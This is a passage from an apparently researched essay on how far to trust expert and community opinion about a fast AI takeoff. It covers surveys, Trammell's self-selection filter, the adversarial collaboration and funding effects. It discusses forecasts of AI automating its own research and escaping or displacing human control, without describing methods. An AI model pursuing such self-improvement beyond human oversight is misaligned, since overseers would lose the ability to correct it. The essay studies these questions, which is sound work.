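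The evidence has raised the chance more than eightfold, to 17%, but the claim is still probably false. To raise the chance to 50%, the evidence would have to be 49 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. To raise it to 90%, the evidence would have to be 441 times as likely. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the chance to 67%, but a second argument that rests on the same assumption as the first might add nothing.

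Clever people have produced persuasive arguments for all sorts of false claims, so few arguments are ten times likelier to exist for a true claim than for a false one. A measurement that would have come out differently if the claim were false is much stronger evidence. However, the starting figure of one in 50 may be too low. If experts gain nothing by being right about a subject, perhaps one in five contrarian claims about it is true, and the same tenfold evidence then raises a claim's probability to 71%. Much of the dispute between Lewis and Yudkowsky is about whether outsiders can tell when experts gain from being right.

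It can also be reasonable to act on a claim that is probably false. A 17% chance that a technology will soon escape human control doesn't justify announcing that it will, but it is too high to ignore.

### Continental drift, cold fusion and COVID-19

The meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that today's continents had once formed a single landmass. Coastlines, fossils and rock formations matched on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Geophysicists objected, correctly, that the forces he proposed were far too weak to move continents. Measurements of the ocean floor did not settle the matter in his favor until the 1960s, so a person who followed the majority would have been wrong for about fifty years.

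A careful modest person would have done somewhat better, because experts were divided. Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain both supported continental drift, and Holmes suggested a more plausible mechanism. Someone using Yudkowsky's approach would have taken Wegener even more seriously, because of the career risks that Messeri described. But Wegener also thought that America and Europe were moving apart about a hundred times as fast as they really are. People who expect a fast takeoff could similarly be right that AI will improve itself but very wrong about the speed.

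In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fleischmann was an eminent electrochemist, not an obvious crank. Within weeks, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Most found nothing, the apparent successes did not hold up, and by November a panel advising the US Department of Energy had found the evidence unpersuasive. Lewis, deferring to scientists, put the chance that cold fusion has ever happened at one in 100,000. Yudkowsky's approach also gives the right answer here. Anyone who confirmed the effect could have expected a fortune and probably a Nobel Prize, so when so many people tried and failed, an outsider had little reason to keep believing in it.

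Rationalists often cite the early weeks of COVID-19 as a case where they were right and the authorities were wrong. In February 2020, people on LessWrong were telling one another to prepare for a pandemic and stock up on supplies. On 29 February, the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks and said masks would not protect them. In early April, American health officials began recommending face coverings for everyone.

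This was less of a victory over experts than it sounds, because the rationalists agreed with epidemiologists such as Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and disagreed with officials and journalists. Lipsitch was warning in February that the virus might infect 40% to 70% of people within a year, so a modest person who had asked the right experts would have been worried too. The stock market is a harder case for both policies. Share prices were at a record high on 19 February, and the rationalist Wei Dai made money by betting that they would fall, which neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky would have advised an amateur to do. But we can't infer from one success how often such warnings are right, since a community that was alarmed by every new virus would also have been early to worry about this one.

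Three famous cases can't settle which policy is better either. Lewis thought that for every maverick who was proved right, there were more who were wrong. He is surely right, since most of those who were wrong never became famous. The pandemic also raises the question of whose opinion the modest person should adopt, which Lewis found difficult.

### Who the experts on takeoff are

Lewis imagined someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether explosives would soon become thousands of times more powerful. Specialists in explosives would have said no, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The physicists were right because the answer depended on the physics of atomic nuclei.

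It is similarly hard to decide which field's experts should answer a question about takeoff. Machine-learning researchers know how people build AI, but few of them study how returns to research change over time. Economists study those returns, but mostly in industries where humans did the research. In a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) used eight specialists in AI forecasting as its experts and compared them with ten superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurately forecasting near-term events. Specialists in AI forecasting have at least thought about the question, but many took up the subject because they already considered it important.

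Forecasts can depend heavily on which experts are asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of several groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median chance of 90% that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years after that, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 50%. The whole sample put the chance of this happening within two years of high-level machine intelligence at about 10%.

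Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote in a 2021 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, that no established field studies when AI will transform the world. There was therefore no expert consensus to support or contradict his own forecasts. He also thought that people who waited for such a field to develop and reach agreement might be too late to do anything.

This is a good reply to the charge that believers in a fast takeoff were defying the experts, because in 2021 there were hardly any experts to defy. But the lack of experts isn't a reason to be confident, since a subject without experts is usually one that nobody understands very well. Lewis suggested that a person in this position should consult experts on neighbouring subjects and ask whether a large group of equally sensible people would reach the same conclusion. If their conclusions would probably vary widely, the person's own probabilities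 should be spread widely too.

### What AI researchers answer when asked

AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, has repeatedly surveyed machine-learning researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct.

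The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents from two leading conferences, about a fifth of those invited. Of those who received this question, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Taking the midpoint of each probability band gives an average of roughly 43%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated nearly all the questions with 2,778 researchers. Slightly more than half now gave the argument at least an even chance.

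So a modest person who deferred to these researchers would not have dismissed the argument, even in 2016. The view was contrarian, but only about a quarter of the researchers considered it very unlikely. The question's wording may have lowered that share, since it sets out an argument without mentioning any objection, and a respondent could agree that the loop *could* have this effect without expecting it to.

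Respondents to the same surveys also estimated how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, which suggests that most of these researchers expected a dramatic acceleration eventually, but not within two years.

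AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580. Respondents to the first survey saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the third survey and 2042 in the fourth. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the fourth survey.

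These answers concern timing and danger, not speed, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. The date of even odds moved from 2042 to 2098 when the organisers asked about machines being able to do every *occupation* instead of every task. Researchers with a settled view of the future would not give answers 56 years apart to two such similar questions. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, since they publish less at these venues than they used to. The respondents also answered well before AI took over most of the programming at those companies.

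### How common the view is in 2026

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They think AI companies may automate all of their research within a few years, and that governments should prepare urgently.

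Chan and colleagues are much less certain about whether an explosion would follow, and call the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed". For the return to research effort, *r*, they use estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But one of the three estimates has a 90% interval from 0.38 to 2.7, which includes both a quick slowdown and an extreme acceleration. They also share Eth and Davidson's concern about estimates from a period when computing power was growing rapidly.

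Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. In 2008 a chief executive who said such things would have had trouble finding investors. In May, Clark (2026) had estimated in *Import AI 455* a 60% or higher chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI could build its own successor without human involvement.

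Experts are far from full agreement. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not co-author the paper. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes some observers who see the beginning of Good's feedback loop in AI companies and others who think AI tools are about as revolutionary for research as spreadsheets were. Field and colleagues found that 20 of their 25 interviewees counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. But 16 of the 25 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies.

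In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found a similar split in a small poll of 103 researchers who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, 21% expected this within two years and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Yet Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 70% thought AI far beyond the best human experts would require a fundamental breakthrough. Many researchers therefore seem to accept that AI will be able to improve itself but doubt that this will lead to a takeoff.

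Taking an intelligence explosion seriously is no longer contrarian, but confidence that one will happen is still unusual outside the communities that have long expected it. The older foom scenario has gained much less support. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. According to its title, the explosion looks likely to come in 2027 "after all". Chan and colleagues claim only that an explosion could happen. Some early believers now point to Hinton's support, but he has endorsed a weaker claim than many of them made.

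### How independent the agreement is

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they didn't all get their opinion from the same source. Lewis extended the oak tree example to show how a shared source can distort an average. Adam is 80% sure, while Beatrice and Charlie, judging for themselves, are each 40% sure, so the average is 53%. If Beatrice hears Adam first, moves to 60% and reports only that, the average of the three reports rises to 60%. It rises even though nobody has learned anything new about the tree, because Adam's opinion is now counted one and a half times.

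A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. Each person announces a mixture of their own impression and the average guess so far. The more they defer to the average, the longer the crowd takes to reach the right weight. The result is unpublished but easy to explain, since people who mostly repeat the average add very little information to it. If many researchers have moved towards expecting a fast takeoff because respected colleagues did, the shift in opinion overstates how much the evidence for one has grown.

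The evidence behind the September paper comes from quite a small group. Eth and Davidson, whose model of the feedback loop started much of the recent discussion, are two of its authors. Its estimates of *r* come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Whitfill also worked with Cunningham on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Chan and colleagues thank Ho and Cunningham for their comments. This overlap isn't improper, since few people work on the subject and they naturally read each other's drafts. But if all three works reach the same conclusion, their agreement is closer to evidence from one careful line of research than from three.

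The ideas also have a common origin. Chan and colleagues begin with theories of self-improving machines that go back to Good and Alan Turing, and effective altruists and rationalists did much to keep those theories under discussion when few others were interested. Later believers may still have judged the ideas for themselves. Biologists got the idea of evolution mainly from Darwin, then tested it themselves. Researchers could do the same with theories of self-improving machines, but so far they have had much less to test.

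Commercial interest is a more obvious reason for suspicion. Four of the 22 authors list Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft as an affiliation. Some of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that when the leading AI companies say their product may soon transform the world, they are also telling investors that it is valuable. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei as partly "a positioning statement". Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

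Hype doesn't explain everything these companies say. A chief executive who wants only to impress investors has little reason to call for slower progress and outside evaluators. He might hope that a slowdown would hold back his rivals, but Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators before anyone else had agreed to. Employees of AI companies also see unreleased systems, so some of their confidence may come from evidence that isn't public, though outsiders can't easily tell how much.

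*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points out that concern extends beyond AI companies to Hinton and Bengio. Hinton's testimony is probably the strongest evidence. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind after seeing what language models could do, evidence that neither Yudkowsky nor Good had. Bengio also became much more worried in 2023, although he now leads a non-profit that works on AI safety and so has a professional stake in the subject.

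Lewis suggested that when two groups of experts disagree, we should look at which way people move after hearing both sides. Since 2008, many prominent researchers have moved towards the early believers' view on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and few have publicly moved the other way. A modest person should give this some weight, but perhaps less than the researchers' fame suggests. Some people at the leading companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join those companies, which makes opinion at the companies look more uniform without anyone changing their mind. The academics who remain have their own reasons to sound sceptical, as several admitted.

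Better data would make the question less dependent on who signs which statements. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how fast their systems improve and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers. Economists with no ties to the companies or the rationalists could then estimate *r* themselves.

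## How self-selection can inflate a group's confidence

Agreement can also mislead when nobody has copied anyone else's opinion. If people who find an argument weak stop listening to it, those who know it best will mostly be people who liked it from the start, and they will agree with each other whether or not the argument is good. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the people or arguments we see have been filtered in a way that is related to the conclusion.

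People who worry about AI sometimes complain that their critics haven't engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell wrote an essay on why this complaint can be true and still prove very little. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a LessWrong post, quotes the essay at length and applies it to beliefs about AI.

### Trammell's filter

In Trammell's account, someone comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true, and hears a first round of arguments for it. The person judges how strong the arguments are, with some random error. If they seem too weak, the person leaves. Otherwise the person stays, raises any remaining objections and hears a second round of arguments in reply, and the process repeats.

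Random errors can produce a biased group even if they cancel out across everyone who listens. Suppose an argument deserves five out of ten, and equal numbers of listeners rate it three, four, five, six and seven. If only those who rate it at least six stay, the group's average rating is 6.5, which is a point and a half too high, even though nobody has been dishonest or especially careless.

Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for a fast takeoff in three rounds, one for each premise of Good's argument. If half the audience stays after each round, 125 people remain at the end. Nearly all of them believe in a fast takeoff, because almost everyone who doubted it has left. If the case is more convincing and 70% stay each time, 343 remain, and nearly all of them believe in it too. A visitor would find the same agreement in both groups and would have to ask how many people had left to learn which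 case was more convincing.

Counting everyone who heard all three rounds, including those who rejected the last one, helps only a little. In the 70% case, 490 people hear the third round and 343 accept it, so 70% of the people who know the whole argument believe it. If all 1,000 people heard every round and judged each one independently, the same 343 would accept all three, but they would be only 34% of those who knew the whole argument.

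Trammell was more disturbed by what happens when people leave at different points. In the same example, 300 people reject the first round, 210 the second and 147 the third. Believers can truthfully tell anyone who rejected a round that 70% of those who heard it found it convincing. Each sceptic's objection therefore seems eccentric, although about two-thirds of the audience rejected one of the rounds.

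The rate at which people leave is only a rough guide to how good an argument is, since people also leave because they are busy or find the subject difficult. Most people who start learning quantum mechanics probably give up, and nearly everyone who finishes believes it. That is no reason to doubt quantum mechanics, because physicists can point to experiments whose results don't depend on who stays on the course. People who expect a fast takeoff have much less evidence of that kind.

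Noosphere89 adds that a few people may be far better at a subject than everyone else. From outside, a small group that has understood something important would then look much like one produced by a filter. Raemon, a LessWrong user, commented that critics' replies had helped convince him that AI was dangerous. He had read such replies over four years, including Hanson's, and thought they didn't understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence, but thought the selection effect was strong enough to limit how much anyone can learn from arguments.

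Raemon's approach seems sensible, because we can check whether a critic has answered a point without counting how many people agree. But someone who has already accepted every round will tend to find even good objections weak. His test would be more convincing if the judge had no view on AI.

The filter can also make a movement with a bad opening argument look stronger. Another writer, quoted by Noosphere89, compares this to emails from fraudsters who promise a fortune in return for a small fee. An implausible story drives away careful people, so the fraudster doesn't waste time on them. Likewise, if a movement's first claims are silly or its leader is rude, good critics won't bother with the rest, and members may conclude that nobody can refute it. This can happen even if everyone in the movement is sincere.

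### One-sided effort

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, thinks selection affects the arguments as well as the people. Organisations pay researchers to work out why AI might be dangerous and others to spread their conclusions, but no community has put as much effort into finding reasons against. Suppose there are twenty good arguments on each side, and people have found fifteen for danger and five against. A conscientious reader who studied all the known arguments would think the case for danger much stronger than it is.

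Sempere doesn't dismiss the risk. He objects to people who treat catastrophe as nearly certain, with estimates such as 80% by 2070.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public that hint at how much it matters which arguments people see. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away much of its power, read one argument for thinking so, then estimated again. In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose slightly overall. Forty people is a tiny sample, and the organisers attributed the difference to the counterarguments only afterwards. Still, the result fits Sempere's worry that people respond to the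 arguments in front of them and don't allow for the missing ones.

One effective altruist replied that every popular claim has been through some filter. People presumably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but they can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When both sides have had advocates for decades, the missing arguments can usually be found in a few minutes. Even ten times as much effort on one side matters less when people are looking for their thousandth argument than for their tenth. If people in the earlier example had found nineteen of the arguments for danger and fifteen of those against, a reader would get a fairly accurate picture.

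This is a good reply on the long-debated question of whether AI could be dangerous, but it is weaker on the speed of takeoff. Most serious estimates of *r*, the return to research effort, are only a few years old and come from a handful of people, so there may be important objections that nobody has written down yet, and a search would miss them. The same effective altruist also conceded that work on the sceptical side had been shallower, because the points someone comes up with for an office conversation or a newspaper column differ from those they would find by working on the problem full time. This is quite close to Sempere's complaint.

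### Recruiting at universities

Since effective altruists tend to join young, student groups strongly influence who becomes a member. Some people sympathetic to the movement think these groups put off the students they need most. In one account, the organisers of an introductory course invited a student to criticise the basic arguments. When he did, they thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and built the following sessions on the claims he had questioned. The account also describes organisers who read from scripts and logged conversations in the kind of database sales teams use.

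The suggested cause is that groups judge their success by how many highly engaged members they produce. A student who likes finding flaws in arguments takes longer to persuade than one who is looking for a purpose in life, so a busy organiser has a reason to spend time on the second student. Small differences like this can compound. Suppose 500 careful students and 500 easily persuaded ones come to a first meeting, and 40% of the careful students and 80% of the others stay after each of three meetings. That leaves 32 careful students and 256 others. The careful students are now only a ninth of the group, and some of the remaining members will recruit next year's students.

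No one knows how many sceptical people leave, because the evidence is a few stories about friends, and people who walk out of a meeting rarely explain why. The critic who told those stories eventually joined, after getting to know older members who argued well and never tried to convert anyone. So people can join in other ways, some of which may suit sceptics better.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

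If people doubt mainly because they haven't heard enough, then better-informed people should worry more, and teaching the others should make them worry more too. Several studies have tested parts of this. Their questions were about danger from AI, not the speed of takeoff, so they provide little evidence about whether a fast takeoff is likely, but they can help us judge how the filter works.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and about ten worked on AI safety. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Even the "AI alignment problem",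 the basic problem of making AI pursue human values, was equally unfamiliar to 33%.

People who knew the ideas better were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

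Trammell's filter would produce the same pattern. An engineer who finds the first argument about AI risk silly won't go on to read about instrumental convergence, so scepticism may cause ignorance of the term rather than result from it. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Even part of this correlation may be due to the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their jobs and were far more worried than anyone else. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship in AI safety.

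Field also ran a small experiment that avoided the problem of people choosing what to read by randomly assigning each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology or AI, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A short extract also gives people little more than the first round of arguments that Trammell describes.

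The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants much more time in an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project followed a 2022 tournament, also run by the institute, in which superforecasters and AI specialists failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants in the tournament had hardly met the arguments before. The institute had already finished the follow-up when he wrote this, and its results let us check his explanation.

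The institute recruited eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven who weren't. The concerned group were all specialists, recommended by other effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks in spring 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

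The two groups' estimates changed little. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

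Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so it would be unfair to say that these sceptics hadn't engaged with them. A commenter on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, went further. He thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade careful people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. He would have felt differently if the sceptics had raised their estimates to even 1% or 2%.

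The result is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the institute chose the sceptics for their scepticism. In Trammell's thought experiment, people picked at random have to hear everything. A group picked for its strong disagreement will contain few people whom the arguments could easily persuade. The concerned participants came recommended by a community that had already accepted the arguments. With groups from opposite ends, we should expect opinions to change little whether the arguments are good or bad.

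The sceptics' stubbornness about AI is not very unusual, since scholars in adversarial collaborations on other subjects often fail to change their minds too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers were asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about 34% described some shift, 24% described none and 41% gave a complicated answer.

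Rosenberg and colleagues did find a difference that closely fits this filter. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. A person who distrusts long chains of reasoning will probably drop out of one early, whatever its subject. Those who reach the end will then trust such reasoning more than most people do, but they won't necessarily be better at it. But the difference could also arise because people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps, while their opponents can point out that nothing like it has happened before.

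The two groups also disagreed on a question closely related to takeoff. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics therefore expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after AI became very capable. Further argument about when human-level AI will arrive would probably not have brought the groups together.

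### What one argument or one evening can do

The main poll by AI Impacts comes closer to Trammell's imagined test, because the 500 people in it had not come to hear about AI risk. After each person read one of eleven arguments, 20% raised their estimate of the danger, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Roughly 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, a gap that could be due to chance.

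One of the eleven arguments was a control. The organisers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it did little to raise their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was and then cut his estimate from 26% to zero. Answers like these suggest that many people were guessing or not reading carefully, and the organisers called the poll "small and scrappy". The poll does show that a brief argument has little effect on people who haven't chosen to hear it, but we can't tell from it what they would think after several rounds.

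A self-selected audience behaves differently. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after the event.

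The 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising theirs, six lowering theirs and 54 making no change. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

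Most of the filtering seems to have happened before the talk. The audience's median estimate beforehand was already in the 40% to 60% range, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people already knew and how worried they were on arrival. If learning about the subject had made them worried, newcomers to it should have arrived less worried. More likely, people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are already worried, whether or not they have read much.

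There was a smaller selection effect during the evening, when another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Kestin and Soares left them out of the main analysis, and nobody knows whether they were unconvinced, had to leave or ignored the second survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 percentage points instead of 6.4, and lower still if some of them became less confident.

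The survey also had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard Soares debate a committed sceptic. Some people may have felt expected to give a higher number the second time, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. We can't tell from the survey whether the newcomers were right to change their estimates. But their confidence in those estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, far more than the average of 0.3. That looks premature after about an hour spent mostly with one advocate. If such newcomers are also the most likely to go on to the next event, a group could grow more confident without learning much.

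### Sceptics select themselves too

The people who leave also form groups. In the 70% example, 657 of the original 1,000 leave, and nearly all of them reject the conclusion. A visitor to a conference of these 657 would find as much agreement as at a conference of the 343 believers. 300 of the 657 left after the first round and never heard the answer to their objection. If they mostly talk to one another, they may come to think that no answer exists.

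Sceptics can make the complaint about engagement too. Field found that the people most worried about AI were slightly less familiar with standard ideas in machine learning, so they could say that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works. This argument has the same weakness as the claim about instrumental convergence. People may choose engineering because they enjoy it and find speculation about superintelligence dull, and neither preference need reflect a judgement on the evidence.

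Outside a few communities, social pressure has mostly favoured doubt. The idea of machines overthrowing humanity sounds like science fiction, and some people who now believe it say they struggled for a long time to take it seriously. Anyone afraid of looking foolish would have left in the first round, however good the arguments in later rounds were.

Some effective altruists already correct for self-selection. They find the arguments for danger persuasive, but lower their estimates to around 5% because they distrust how they came across those arguments. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the reduction should be, and 5% may just be a number people choose when they can't rule something out. Self-selection among believers also isn't a good reason to adopt the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, because the sceptics are a self-selected group too.

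## Uniformity, funding and the lack of outside review

A self-selected group can still correct its mistakes if its members notice different things, say what they notice and let outsiders check their work. Critics doubt that effective altruists do this well, and some of the most detailed criticism has come from inside the movement. In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published a critique of more than 20,000 words. They admired much about the movement, and had written most of the text before FTX collapsed. They admitted that they couldn't document some of their claims, which came from personal experience.

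### Similar people and shared mistakes

The critics called the typical effective altruist "Sam", a white man under 40 who comes from a well-off Western European or North American family and studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. They argued that a community of Sams would have the same blind spots however intelligent its members were. They thought this especially dangerous in a field where events rarely prove anyone wrong. Someone who is wrong about takeoff, for example, may not find out for decades.

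Suppose, for example, that one reader checking a paper finds 80% of its mistakes. A second reader who overlooks the same mistakes adds nothing. A weaker reader who finds only 60%, but whose oversights are independent of the first reader's, brings the total to 92%.

The critics relied on research into collective intelligence, the study of how well groups solve problems together, to argue that social skill often matters more than skill at the task. The best-known evidence is a 2010 study by the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues, who tested 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, and the members' average intelligence predicted this only weakly. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared the talking fairly evenly. But in 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar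 tests and found that individual intelligence explained most of a group's performance. The groups in these studies were also small and worked together for a few hours, unlike a movement that has argued about AI for twenty years.

Lu Hong and Scott Page gave a famous mathematical argument for diversity in 2004. In their computer model, problem-solvers look for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checks the numbers that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher number. In a group, each member starts where the last one stopped, until no member can find a higher number. Hong and Page compared groups of the ten best individual solvers with groups of ten chosen at random, and on average the random groups ended on higher numbers. The best solvers tended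 to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that a random group of solvers from a large enough pool will almost certainly beat a group of the pool's best. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, but that for every wrong answer somebody in the pool can find a better one. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the assumptions practically guarantee the conclusion. In the proof, the pool is so large that it contains many copies of the best solver, so the group of "the best" is that one solver repeated and gets stuck wherever that solver does.

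Her objection is valid against the theorem but doesn't refute the computer model, in which the best solvers differ from one another. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues found a more important limit in 2019. When they made neighbouring numbers in the circle more alike, so that a method that worked in one place would probably work elsewhere, the groups of top performers did better than the random ones. Whether diversity beats ability therefore depends on the problem.

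The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer when they see it. People arguing about takeoff can't do this, because nobody can look at two estimates of *r*, the return to research effort, and see which is more accurate. A diverse group might suggest more answers and still have no way to choose between them.

The kind of diversity also matters. If the second reader in the earlier example found only 5% of the mistakes, the total would rise from 80% to just 81%. A group of programmers and philosophers estimating *r* would probably gain most from people who have managed research laboratories or measured productivity in other industries. The critics of 2023 also asked for this kind of diversity. They complained that effective altruists ignored futures studies, where scholars had recognised decades earlier that numerical forecasts work badly over long periods and had turned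 to exploring several possible scenarios. Their reasons for doing so are relevant to anyone who is 90% sure of a fast takeoff.

Effective altruists disagree about the speed of takeoff much more than the picture of Sam suggests. Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued about it for years. *Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, a 2026 defence of the movement, credits Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, with the best arguments against an imminent intelligence explosion. Ord still thinks one is reasonably likely.

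Opponents can still share an unquestioned assumption. The 2023 critics said that effective altruists treat intellectual ability as a single quantity. If that is a mistake, it directly affects the takeoff debate, because the model behind *r* puts an AI's usefulness for research into one number, which fits badly with Hanson's picture of many separate tools. Two people who disagree about whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.4 could both be assuming that one number can describe the process.

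### Money and dissent

Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics Part 1*, describes three ways in which effective altruists' money may distort research. It can buy prestige, for example by paying for institutes at famous universities. It can draw researchers to topics they would not otherwise have chosen. It can also favour certain opinions, either because researchers try to please their funders or because funders honestly prefer work that makes sense to them. Such a preference can fill a field with people who agree, even if nobody changes their mind or hides anything.

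A few funders pay for much of the work on AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer published the piece anyway, which suggests that funded groups can safely make at least some criticisms.

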